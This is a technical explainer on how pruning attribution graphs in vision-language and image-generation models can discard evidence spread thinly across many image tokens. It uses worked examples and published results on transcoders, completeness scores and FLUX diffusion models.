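# Loss of spatially distributed visual evidence when attribution graphs are pruned

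## How an image becomes a small attribution graph

An attribution graph diagrams the computation behind a single output of a neural network. Its nodes are parts of the input, internal units of the model and candidate outputs, and each edge has a number measuring how much one node adds to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes the method for text-only language models. Researchers have since adapted it to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input. Even a short prompt produces a graph too large to read, so researchers prune it by deleting the nodes and edges that have little effect, then study what remains.

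In a hypothetical case, someone shows a vision-language model a close-up of blue cloth and asks what the fabric is. The model correctly answers "denim". The diagonal ribs of the cloth's twill weave run across the whole photograph, but the published graph contains next to nothing from the picture. It has a unit for the word "fabric" in the question, a few for clothing and textiles, and one that promotes the word "denim". The model may have guessed from the question, or the ribs may have contributed to the answer through a couple of hundred places in the image, none with a large enough contribution to survive pruning on its own. To tell which happened, a reader has to know how the graph was reduced to this size.

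### Patches, tokens and features

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google. The model's image encoder divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, the units that a vision transformer takes as input. Each of the 4,096 patches is 14 pixels wide. The model then pools them into 256 image tokens, on average 16 patches per token. These tokens are vectors that enter the language model alongside the text tokens. The encoder's attention layers have already mixed information between patches by this stage, so an image token can carry information from well outside its own area of the picture.

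The language model itself has 34 layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position. Both add their results to the residual stream, the running vector at each position.

Single neurons in an MLP make poor nodes for a graph because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers work with features instead. A feature is a learned direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and that the analyst treats as one unit of computation. To get features that can stand in for an MLP, they train a transcoder, a sparse substitute that receives the same input x as the MLP and learns to give the same output:

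z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are the feature activations. They far outnumber the dimensions of x, and nearly all are zero. Yang and colleagues enforce this sparsity by keeping only the 48 largest activations at each position in each layer. They train one transcoder per layer. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the paths through the graph. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output took 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

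A node in the graph is one feature at one position, so a feature for diagonal ribs that is active on 200 image tokens makes 200 nodes. With 48 active features in each of 34 layers at 256 positions, a single image can add as many as 417,792 nodes, not counting any from text. Long texts have the same problem. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) notes that node counts grow with sequence length and that graphs of long conversations become cumbersome to inspect.

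### A linear copy of the model, for one input

Transcoders are imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped their largest one into an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They therefore build the graph from a more exact local replacement model, which holds for only one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators. In a copy of the model, they freeze both at the recorded values, replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position as a constant. The copy's outputs then match the original's exactly, but the construction guarantees this, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

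With those parts frozen, the input to every feature is a linear function of the features before it, and an exact accounting becomes possible. The contribution of a source node s to a target node t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is its linear effect, meaning how much the target's input would change per unit of the source's activation. For per-layer transcoders w is a product of three things: the vector that the source feature writes, the frozen network's way of carrying that vector to the target's layer and position, and the vector along which the target reads. Contributions can be positive or negative. The pre-activation of a target, its value before the ReLU or a similar threshold applies, is then the sum of its incoming contributions (constant bias terms aside):

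h(t) = Σ A(s→t), over all earlier nodes s

Nothing is missing from the full graph. If 200 image tokens each add a little to a textile feature, the graph has 200 small edges, and h(t) includes their sum.

The constants that correct the transcoder's errors appear in the graph as error nodes. Yang and colleagues write the transcoder error as e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x), the part of the MLP's output that the features fail to reproduce. An error node contributes to later nodes like any other node, but it has no incoming edges and no label, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a bad case in which the prompt was a request for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't trace the model's refusal back to its source.

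Freezing the attention patterns also means the graph shows what moved from an image token to the end of the question, but not why attention went to that token. Changing the pruning threshold can't recover this information. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes it with "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output. It leaves out the interesting part, which is the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". The researchers found many prompts where this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

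### The pruning algorithm

The pruning algorithm first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value, then divides each node's incoming weights by their total so that they add up to 1. The resulting shares form a table A, with a row for each target node and a column for each source node.

An entry of A covers one step only, and most features affect the output through other features. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ gives all three-step paths, and so on. Edges only run forward through the model, so the series comes to an end, and its sum has a closed form:

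B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of B is the total strength of all paths from one node to another. The algorithm reads off the rows that belong to the output candidates, weights them by the probability the model gave to each candidate, and arrives at one number per node, its influence.

For example, suppose the output "denim" receives +3 from a twill feature and −1 from a feature that promotes "corduroy". Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which no longer show that the second contribution was negative. Suppose the twill feature in turn receives 2 from a feature on an image token and 2 from an error node, a share of 0.5 each. The image feature and the error node then each have an influence of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

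To prune the nodes, the algorithm sorts them from most to least influential and keeps them as long as their running total is at most 80% of the sum of all influences. In the example, the sum is 1.75. The twill feature brings the running total to 43%, and the image feature brings it to 64%. The error node would bring it to 86%, so the algorithm removes that node and the corduroy feature, which comes after it.

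The algorithm prunes the edges next. It first recomputes each surviving edge's share of its target's input on the smaller graph, so the shares of every node's remaining inputs add up to 1 again, however much the first pass removed. It then scores each edge by multiplying its share by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total score.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond "very roughly speaking" to the share of influence on the output that pruning removes. The small example shows why the correspondence is only rough. The twill feature's 0.75 already includes the 0.375 that reaches it from the image, so the sum counts that influence twice, and keeping 80% of the sum does not mean keeping 80% of the evidence.

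The default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. They set the values by hand to keep the important paths while leaving a graph that a person can read. Others have carried this choice into their own defaults. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for the method, lets the user set both thresholds, and its own example uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. *CIRCUS* (2026) makes the choice matter less by pruning the same graph under many pairs of thresholds and scoring each edge by the fraction of runs in which it survives. This protects a reader from edges that appear at only one setting, but it does little for weak edges, which will tend to drop out in most of the runs and so get a low score.

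With images, another cut can come before any of this. Hanna and colleagues let users limit how many feature nodes the library processes, because the number of active features grows with input length. The package page of one fork of the library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a default limit of 7,500. An image with Gemma's dimensions and 48 active features per layer and position could have more than fifty times that many. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar limit for long prompts. They build the graph backwards from the output, follow the most influential nodes first, and stop at a set number.

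### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and input tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. The stricter replacement score is the share of total path strength that comes from paths running from the input tokens through features to the output, rather than from paths that start at an error node.

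Completeness and replacement scores can differ widely. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer ones. The corresponding replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. Losses multiply along a path, so four steps that each keep 78% of their input leave 37%. This matters for images because Yang and colleagues work with per-layer transcoders, where chains are longer. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement, for its cross-layer transcoders on two text models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

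For a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues compute the same scores but count every pruned node as error. They give the results for one text prompt, which asks the model to finish an acronym:

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Going from the first row to the default removes 181 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17, less than 0.001 per node. Going from the default to the last row removes only 28 more nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12, over four times as much per node. So even on a short text prompt, a long tail of nodes that seem negligible individually accounts for a good part of the score. The table covers only one prompt and doesn't show how long the tail is for an image.

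### What pruning removes, and what the transcoder never had

The pruned residual is everything that the pruning rules removed, whether by threshold or by a limit on the number of nodes. It is unrelated to the residual stream. It consists mostly of features that the transcoder found, which have activations and often labels. A researcher can recover them by raising a threshold or a node limit and rerunning the computation. Transcoder error, by contrast, exists before any pruning because the features failed to reproduce part of what the MLP did, and reducing it requires a better transcoder.

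A pruned completeness score combines the losses from transcoder error and from pruning. At the default threshold, the acronym graph scores 0.70, which is 0.30 short of full completeness. Since the same graph scores 0.87 with milder pruning, transcoder error can explain at most 0.13 of that shortfall, and pruning must account for at least 0.17. A reader who saw only the 0.70 could not separate the two. Interpreting the denim graph depends on this distinction, because a bare image side could mean that the weave features fell below the threshold, that the transcoder had no good features for weaves and the evidence sits in error nodes, that the picture acted mainly by steering attention, or that the model did guess.

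A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers often simplify it further for the figure in a paper. They pick out the nodes that seem to matter and merge similar ones into groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

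Even a high completeness score wouldn't show whether the pruned features matter causally, because it adds up edge weights from one run of the model on one input, without changing anything in the model. Ablation is a causal test. It replaces chosen activations with zero, an average or values from another input, and measures the effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses that need such tests, and they checked whether influence predicts the results. On 20 prompts, a feature's influence was a better predictor of how ablating it affected the output than its activation or its direct edge to the output. Between pairs of features, influence and ablation effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. These results give reasonable support for using influence to find the single feature that matters most, but the experiments ablated features one at a time, while pruning removes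 hundreds or thousands together.

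## Why many small contributions can be lost together

Only attention layers can carry information from an image to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. An attention head at that position scores every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted sum of what it reads from those tokens. Some judgements, such as recognising the weave of a cloth, can draw on the whole picture. A head may then attend about evenly to all 256 image tokens, giving each a weight of about 1/256, or 0.4%.

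### How attention divides a signal

These weights pass directly into the attribution graph. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge adds up all the linear paths between two features, and every path through a head has that head's attention weight as a factor. If a source feature has activation a(j) on image token j, its contribution to a target t through one head is

A(j→t) = a(j) × α(j) × g

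where α(j) is the attention weight on token j, and g is the effect that one unit of the feature would have on the target if the head attended to nothing else. Apart from a positive scaling factor that comes from normalisation, g is the same for every image token.

Suppose a feature for diagonal ribs is equally active on all 256 tokens, and a × g is 2.56. A head that attends to only one token gives the graph a single edge of 2.56. A head that attends evenly to all of them gives it 256 edges of 0.01. The target receives 2.56 in both cases, so the model may well give the same answer, but pruning can keep the single large edge and remove all 256 small ones.

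Attention spreads out partly for arithmetic reasons. A head computes its weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most D, no weight can exceed e^D/n. With D = 2 and 256 tokens, the ceiling is 2.9%. The paper also shows that the attention weights of a model trained on sets of up to 16 items drift towards uniform on larger sets. The result about single weights requires only bounded scores, but a further theorem about whole transformers assumes a finite vocabulary, which text has and images lack.

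A single image token can still receive a large share of the attention if its score is far enough above the others. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this lead must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens to keep the token's share constant. For example, to receive half the attention when 15 other tokens have equal scores, a token needs a lead of ln 15, or about 2.7. With 255 other tokens, it needs a lead of about 5.5.

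Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) prove in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* that the output of attention, a weighted sum over n tokens, converges to a fixed limit as n grows. For tokens drawn from a bounded region, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A finer grid over the same cloth would therefore weaken each edge but leave a head's output much the same.

Spreading attention can worsen a model's performance when a task depends on one item. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the relevant document in very large text collections to this spreading, and tests remedies such as multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. For a texture, however, the model may need an average over the whole surface. Spreading attention then does the model no harm, and the problem arises only when someone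 prunes the graph.

Perfectly even attention is an extreme case. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) describes attention maps as often sparse in practice, with examples including a vision transformer that puts most of its attention on a few salient patches. *SEMA* (2025) likewise cites evidence that, in image tasks, softmax attention stays focused where linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, does not. A head that concentrates on five image tokens produces five fairly strong edges, which pruning would probably keep. The theorems show that weak edges can carry a strong signal, but not how often this happens when a model processes images of cloth.

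### Three pruning rules on one target

Take a hypothetical target, a feature for woven fabric at the end of the question. It receives 256 image contributions of 0.01, which sum to 2.56. Six other nodes contribute 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.14, which sum to 3.44. The total is 6.0. The image supplies 43% of it, more than twice as much as the largest of the six, yet no image edge supplies even 0.2%. Assume also that the image edges differ in some distant decimal place, so that a rule can rank them. The six stronger edges survive all three of these rules, and the image bears the whole loss:

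| Rule | Image edges deleted | Share of total lost | Share of image evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every edge below 0.02 | 256 | 43% | 100% |
| Keep the 50 strongest sources | 212 | 35% | 83% |
| Keep the strongest edges up to 80% of the total | 120 | 20% | 47% |

The fixed cut-off removes the most evidence and makes the loss hardest to detect. After the standard algorithm recomputes the shares, the strongest source appears to supply 35% of the target's input, up from 20%.

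The 80% rule does what it promises and loses only a fifth of the total. But the promise covers the total and no particular part of it. If a rule keeps a fraction p of the total and the image supplies a fraction s, the share of the image evidence that the rule can delete is at most

(1 − p) / s, or 100% if that is smaller

In the example, this maximum is 0.20/0.43, or 47%, and the loss reaches it because every image edge is weaker than every other edge. Pruning can remove an entire image if the image supplies no more than 1 − p of the total. If each image token contributed 0.00336, the image would supply 0.86 out of 4.30, or 20%. The other six nodes would supply the required 80%, so the rule would delete the whole image.

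Dividing the image into more tokens affects some pruning rules more than others. If the same 2.56 is split among 1,024 tokens, each contributes 0.0025. The 80% rule still deletes 47% of the image evidence, but the limit of 50 sources now deletes 96%, up from 83%. A cut-off of 0.005 deletes every image edge, though it would have kept them all when there were 256. Results from a fixed cut-off or a node limit therefore depend on how finely a model divides its images, and someone comparing two models could mistake this effect for a difference in how they use the picture.

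Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use both a fixed cut-off and a cumulative rule in graphs of text-only models. They study failures by asking why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one. Each node is the whole hidden state of one token at one layer, and each edge measures how much of the difference between the two tokens' logits, the model's raw output scores, flows along it. They recommend a fixed cut-off for edges when magnitudes are comparable across layers. In their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the magnitudes for the last token are not comparable, because its relevance to the difference rises from an average of 0.66 at the embedding layer to 18.85 at the final layer. A cut-off of 0.01 is 1.5% of the first value and 0.05% of the second, so it is much stricter at the embedding layer, where the signal enters the model.

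The cumulative rule avoids this problem by pruning each pair of layers separately. Within each pair, it keeps the edges with the largest absolute values until they reach a set fraction of the pair's total. This guarantees that every pair keeps that fraction, but not that every target or type of input within the pair does. If one target has strong inputs and another has only weak ones, the rule can remove all of the weak ones.

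Tan and colleagues set the fraction at 85% in their experiments, which would delete 90 image edges and 35% of the image evidence in the woven-fabric example. They also discard every node with a relevance below 0.01, however large the combined relevance of those nodes. If each of 256 image tokens had a relevance of 0.009, this cut-off would remove the entire image, even though the tokens would together add 2.3 to the logit difference, enough to multiply the odds between the two answers by ten. Tan and colleagues count a logit difference of 1 as a meaningfully strong preference.

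The last pruning step deletes every node that no longer has a path to the answer. This can remove a node that has a strong input but weak outgoing edges, along with any node that reached the answer only through it.

The woven-fabric example considers only one target, whereas the standard algorithm ranks each node in a real graph by its influence through all its targets. An image node that feeds many features weakly can therefore rank above the threshold. But the algorithm also ranks it against every other node in the graph, including text nodes unrelated to fabric, and this can push it below the threshold. Which effect is stronger will vary from graph to graph.

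### Shared signs and random signs

Small contributions matter as a group only if they have the same sign. A thousand contributions of +0.01 sum to 10. If each sign is random and independent of the others, most of the contributions cancel out, and the sum is typically about √1000 × 0.01, or 0.3, in size. The gap widens as the number of contributions grows, because the same-sign sum grows in proportion to that number, while the random-sign sum typically grows with its square root.

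Both the standard algorithm and the rules of Tan and colleagues use absolute values, which are the same in both cases. If the 256 image edges in the example had random signs, their sum would typically be about 0.16, positive or negative. The 80% rule would still delete 120 of them. The deleted edges would typically sum to about 0.11 in magnitude, around 3% of the target's actual input, but would count as a 20% loss under the rule. A completeness score also uses absolute shares, so a low score for a pruned image graph does not prove that evidence has been lost.

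The formula for a single head gives some reason to expect a texture's contributions to share a sign. ReLU activations and softmax weights are never negative, and g has the same sign for every image token, so all of one feature's contributions through one head must have the same sign. For example, a rib feature that supports "denim" from the top left corner also supports it from everywhere else the head reads that feature.

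This argument has limits. The value of g varies across features and heads, so contributions summed over everything active in the image can still cancel substantially. A feature whose effect passes through several layers can also have both positive and negative effects. Some architectures also allow negative attention weights. *SEMA* discusses differential attention, which does this by subtracting one attention matrix from another. In an ordinary transformer, it is safest to sum one feature over many positions, because a sum over a thousand unrelated features is much more likely to be mostly noise.

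### Redundant and cancelling contributions

Each image edge in the example contributes to the target and is not redundant, even though deleting one lowers the target only from 6.00 to 5.99. Contributions are redundant if any one of them, or any small group, is enough to produce the effect, so that the rest add nothing. Distributed evidence adds up across tokens, so half the image tokens give half the support, and the model needs all of them to get the full 2.56.

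In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues formalise part of this distinction by treating the inputs to a component as a logic gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They looked for these gates in GPT-2 small, a text model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They then removed either one or two random edges into the same component, repeated this 30 times for each component, and measured how much the output distribution changed.

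Removing one input to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one input to an OR gate did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two inputs did significantly more damage than removing one. ADDER gates also contributed more to the output than AND or OR gates. So additive evidence is important in at least one text circuit, where the inputs are few and strong.

The method doesn't extend easily to a texture, because Chen and colleagues define an ADDER gate as one where every input contributes significantly on its own. In the woven-fabric example, removing one image edge reduces the total by 0.17%, and removing two reduces it by 0.33%. An experimenter would see no effect either time, just as with an OR gate that has three or more inputs. A search for large individual effects would miss these edges or misclassify them as redundant. Distinguishing small additive contributions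 from redundancy requires intervening on much larger groups of edges.

The same edges can be additive in one respect and redundant in another. Suppose the woven-fabric feature becomes active only when its input exceeds 4.0. The six other nodes supply 3.44, so the feature is inactive without the image, and any 57 of the 256 image tokens are enough to activate it. The other 199 are then redundant for activating the feature, although every token affects how strongly it is active. With the 136 image edges that survive the 80% rule, the input would be 4.8, well above the threshold, even though the rule deleted almost half of the image evidence. Pruning can therefore remove a large share of the evidence without removing the explanation of the answer, and which loss matters to a reader depends on the claim.

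When contributions cancel, pruning can cause the opposite error and make evidence appear where there was none. Suppose half of the 256 image tokens contribute +0.0101 each and the other half −0.0099. They sum to +0.03, so the image has almost no effect on the target. Their absolute sizes still add up to 2.56, and the absolute total across all edges is still 6.0. To reach 80% of that total, the rule keeps the six strong edges, then all 128 positive image edges because they are slightly larger, then about seven of the negative ones. The pruned graph then shows the image supporting the target by 1.22, and a reader would conclude that the picture strongly suggested woven fabric. This error comes from a tiny difference in size between the two groups, and raising the threshold from 80% to 85% would reduce the apparent support only to about 0.92.

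### The case for pruning

One good reason to delete small edges is that many of them may be noise. Ameisen and colleagues say they prune to raise the signal-to-noise ratio. In another part of their work, they compared the fixed weights between 1,000 features with records of which features were active together over about 150 million tokens. The smallest weights very often joined pairs that were never active together, so those weights probably had no effect on what the model did.

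This supports the general suspicion of small connections, but it is weaker evidence about the edges in a graph, which includes only features that are active on the prompt. Size also did not separate the useful weights from the useless ones, since a significant proportion of the very largest positive weights were unused too.

Evidence in text also seems concentrated enough for pruning to work well. Tan and colleagues examined 60 failures in instruction-following, coding, mathematics and long agent tasks, and found that the ten highest-ranked content tokens held an average of 52% of the attribution. Masking tokens in order of rank turned the model away from its error in all 60 cases, and took an average of only 1.7 tokens. In the woven-fabric example, the top ten image tokens hold only 4% of the image evidence, and masking two of them would change almost nothing.

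These figures may overstate how concentrated the evidence in text is. Tan and colleagues kept only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark. They selected cases with an identifiable wrong token and a single replacement that corrected the answer, and these may tend to have simple causes. Even so, a reader who prunes a graph of a text prompt can reasonably expect to keep the most important tokens.

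Pruning also saves the reader time. The woven-fabric feature is only one node in the graph, and keeping 98% of its input takes 250 edges. Of these, 244 come from the image. If they all belong to the rib feature, a reader who has worked out from one edge what that feature responds to learns little more from the other 243. Lowering the threshold would make the graph more complete, but it would add so many edges that the graph would be almost useless.

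Pooling contributions over positions would solve most of this problem. If a tool adds up the rib feature's contributions from all image tokens before pruning, the image becomes a single source contributing 2.56, the largest of seven. Four edges are then enough to meet the 80% rule, and they account for 88% of the total. The reader can no longer see where in the image the support came from, but this matters little for a texture that fills the frame. Ameisen and colleagues already add up edges when they merge similar features into groups for a diagram. But they do this after pruning, when the group in this example would contain only the 136 surviving image nodes, with a combined contribution of 1.36.

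## Image and text compared in the same graphs

One published tool does pool contributions over positions. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses it to trace FLUX.1[schnell], a Black Forest Labs model that generates images from written prompts. The model processes image and text side by side, so the same method produces graphs for both, and readers can compare how much each kind leaves out.

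FLUX.1[schnell] is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture, here over four denoising steps. At each step it processes 1,024 image positions, which hold patches of the unfinished picture, and 512 text positions, most of which hold only padding because prompts are short. In the first 19 blocks, image and text have separate streams with their own MLPs and exchange information only through attention. Another 38 blocks then process them together. Mazur and colleagues train 32 per-layer transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, and do not trace the later blocks.

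Their graphs also differ in their target, which is one feature at one position and one denoising step, such as a feature for cat eyes on a single patch, whereas the target in a language model is usually an output token. As before, the tool freezes attention and normalisation. The target's pre-activation h is therefore a constant b for the bias terms plus the contributions from earlier features, error nodes, and input nodes for the noisy patches and the prompt tokens.

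### Building the graph on a budget

A single backward pass from the target gives the contribution of every earlier node. The tool discards contributions smaller than 0.001. Finding what drives one of those nodes, called expanding it, takes another backward pass. Expanding every node is infeasible, so the tool stops after 1,000 passes, which take about 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100. It expands the features with the strongest connections to the target, in batches of 50.

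The tool never runs a pass for most active features. Depending on the layer, an image transcoder has between 82 and 605 active features per position on average, so even the sparsest layer has over 80,000 active feature nodes. Truncation-error nodes account for the features that the tool found but did not expand. For each layer, stream and position, the tool adds up these features' contributions to each later node and assigns the sum to one truncation-error node. This preserves the total unless the sum is below 0.001, but the reader can no longer see which features supplied it.

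A truncation-error node has no inputs and no label, like a transcoder-error node. But it belongs to the pruned residual, because a larger budget would restore its features.

The tool pools over positions only after this. It sums each feature's signed contributions over all its expanded positions and keeps a map of where the feature was active. It also merges the error nodes into one per layer, stream and error type, and the input nodes into one per stream. The median graph for an image-stream target shrinks from 10,356 nodes to 900.

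This order limits pooling's ability to recover distributed evidence. Suppose a feature for diagonal ribs contributes 0.01 from each of 256 patches, or 2.56 in total. Every contribution passes the 0.001 cut-off, but the tool then treats each patch as a separate candidate for expansion. If it expands the feature on only three patches, the pooled rib node gets 0.03 and the other 2.53 is counted as truncation error.

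The published graph sizes suggest that pooling merges few positions per feature. The median pooled image graph has 900 nodes, of which no more than about 60 can be error or input nodes. The remaining 840 or so are distinct features made from at most 1,000 expanded ones, so a pooled feature combines about 1.2 positions on average. Mazur and colleagues note that most of the shrinkage comes from merging error and input nodes.

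They pooled late to protect features whose contributions cancel across positions. If pooling came first, such a feature would have a total near zero and might never enter the graph. But late pooling makes features with many weak contributions of the same sign more likely to be pruned.

The tool then prunes the image and text streams separately. In each stream, it keeps the most influential nodes until they cover 80% of that stream's influence. It groups edges by the stream of their source and keeps those in each group up to 98% of the group's total score. Mazur and colleagues explain that image features dominate the deep blocks while text features cluster in the early ones. Pruning with a single ranking could therefore remove a stream from whole layers where it takes part in the computation.

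Separate thresholds also prevent the complete removal of an image that supplies as much as a fifth of the total influence, which could happen under a shared 80% threshold. However small the image's share, the nodes that survive this step together carry at least 80% of the image stream's influence. Error nodes are exempt from node pruning. Mazur and colleagues do not report what a shared threshold would have removed, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

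### How much the graphs account for

Mazur and colleagues checked 86 graphs, 51 with a target in the image stream and 35 with a target in the text stream. For each graph, they divided the target's total, h − b, among the sources that remained and the two kinds of loss. These are the average shares:

| Part of the target's total | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets | Difference in points |
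|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the pruned graph | 46.1% | 84.1% | −38.0 |
| Error nodes (transcoder and truncation) | 30.1% | 3.5% | +26.6 |
| Input nodes | 11.9% | 5.9% | +6.0 |
| Lost to the 0.001 cut-offs | 7.5% | 0.7% | +6.8 |
| Lost in the final pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% | −1.4 |

Features account for less than half of the total for image targets and most of it for text targets. The final pruning step does not cause this gap, because it removes slightly more from the text graphs.

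The cut-offs remove more from image targets (a median of 3.10) than from text targets (1.25). Mazur and colleagues link this to the number of positions, because a pooled edge in an image graph combines about five separate contributions, compared with three in a text graph. Each contribution has to pass the same cut-off, so splitting an edge into more contributions leads to more losses.

In text graphs, the cut-offs removed an average of 5.1% of the total if the sign of each loss is ignored, but only 0.7% if it is included, because the discarded pieces raised some targets and lowered others. For image graphs the two averages are 7.9% and 7.5%, so nearly all of the loss had the same sign as the target's total. At a cut-off of 0.001, it takes thousands of pieces to lose 3.10. Because these tiny contributions add up in a consistent direction, they look more like distributed evidence than noise,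 although they make up only a modest part of the total.

Error nodes account for 26.6 points of the 38-point gap. Mazur and colleagues call it informative to report transcoder error and truncation error separately, but their published shares combine the two. If both kinds of error have the same sign as the total, pruning rules and the budget therefore account for between 11.9% and 42% of an image target's total, and between 6.5% and 10% of a text target's.

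Transcoder error probably explains a good part of the 30%. The image transcoders end training with a normalised error between 0.04 and 0.30, while the text transcoders reach 0.001 to 0.011. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the text MLPs are easier to imitate because they change their input less. They also generated images with all 32 transcoders in place of the MLPs and no error correction. The layout and style survived, and the differences were mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. This was a visual comparison of ten prompts, but it raises the possibility that a graph about a texture lacks evidence that the transcoders never captured and that a larger budget would not recover.

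After pooling, pruning keeps a median of 310 of about 900 nodes for image targets and 493 of about 1,010 for text targets. This goes against the expectation that image evidence has the longer tail. Mazur and colleagues conclude that influence is more concentrated in a few strong features in the image stream and more even in the text stream. Evidence can therefore be spread over many positions and still be concentrated in a few kinds of feature. However, the concentration appears only among features that survived the budget, so it is little evidence about those in truncation error.

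### What these targets can represent

An image-stream target can depend mostly on text. Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image-stream targets at each of the four denoising steps. At the first step, when the picture is still noise, sources in the text stream supplied 89.9% of the absolute contributions. By the last step they supplied 5.4%. The 51 image targets come from a mix of steps, so their averages combine graphs that depend mostly on the prompt with graphs that depend mostly on the picture. Comparing contributions by source at a late step would be closer to the case where someone asks about a finished photograph.

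The targets are not a random sample either. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those from which they could form a testable hypothesis. They are unlikely to form one from a graph whose evidence is mostly in unlabelled error nodes, so this selection may favour targets with clear, concentrated causes.

One of Mazur and colleagues' cases does concern a property of the whole picture, its watercolour style. The graph for a watercolour feature contained no nodes for the depicted object. Its sources included image features for steam and bright multicoloured imagery, and text features for haze and pastel colours. When they strengthened or weakened five such features at every position, the watercolour style grew stronger or weaker and the subject stayed the same. They present this as an illustration and did not have annotators rate the images blind.

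Interventions with blind ratings support the strong parts of the graphs. One set of eight prompts asked for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. The unmodified model produced the requested colour in 36.2% of images. Suppressing its feature for red raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three sources chosen from that feature's graph raised it to 82.1%. Choosing the three sources by how often they were active together with the red feature worked nearly as well, at 76.7%. However, this destroyed the object in 21.7% of images, compared with 13.8% when the sources came from the graph.

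Weak sources received less testing. In an experiment on reflections, Mazur and colleagues suppressed two features that each contributed about 1% as much as the strongest source, and all 85 images stayed unchanged. This supports pruning a couple of weak features after pooling. Across the 86 targets, the effects of ablating single features had a median rank correlation with the graphs of 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets. These ablations covered only the 30 most influential nodes in each graph.

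Mazur and colleagues also traced two other image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-medium). They built 80 graphs for each, all with image-stream targets, so these graphs don't provide a second comparison between image and text targets. They also look much less complete than the FLUX.1[schnell] image graphs. Before pruning, the median gap between the target's total and its listed sources was 20.3% on FLUX.1[dev] and 42.6% on SD3.5-medium, compared with 6.5% for the image targets on FLUX.1[schnell].

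They caution that most of this increase comes from a smaller denominator. On FLUX.1[dev] the median amount missing was 2.55, slightly less than the 3.10 on FLUX.1[schnell], but the median total was only 11.8 instead of 50.5. On SD3.5-medium the total was below 2 in 45 of the 80 graphs, so even a small loss was a large percentage of it. The median gap in the other 35 graphs was 26.5%.

The caveat explains the higher percentages, but it doesn't make the graphs more complete. A graph missing 2.55 of a target's total of 11.8 still leaves out more than a fifth. Mazur and colleagues used the same 0.001 cut-off on all three models, which is stricter for models with weaker features. The higher percentages may therefore partly result from the cut-off, and they don't show that these models use more distributed evidence than FLUX.1[schnell].

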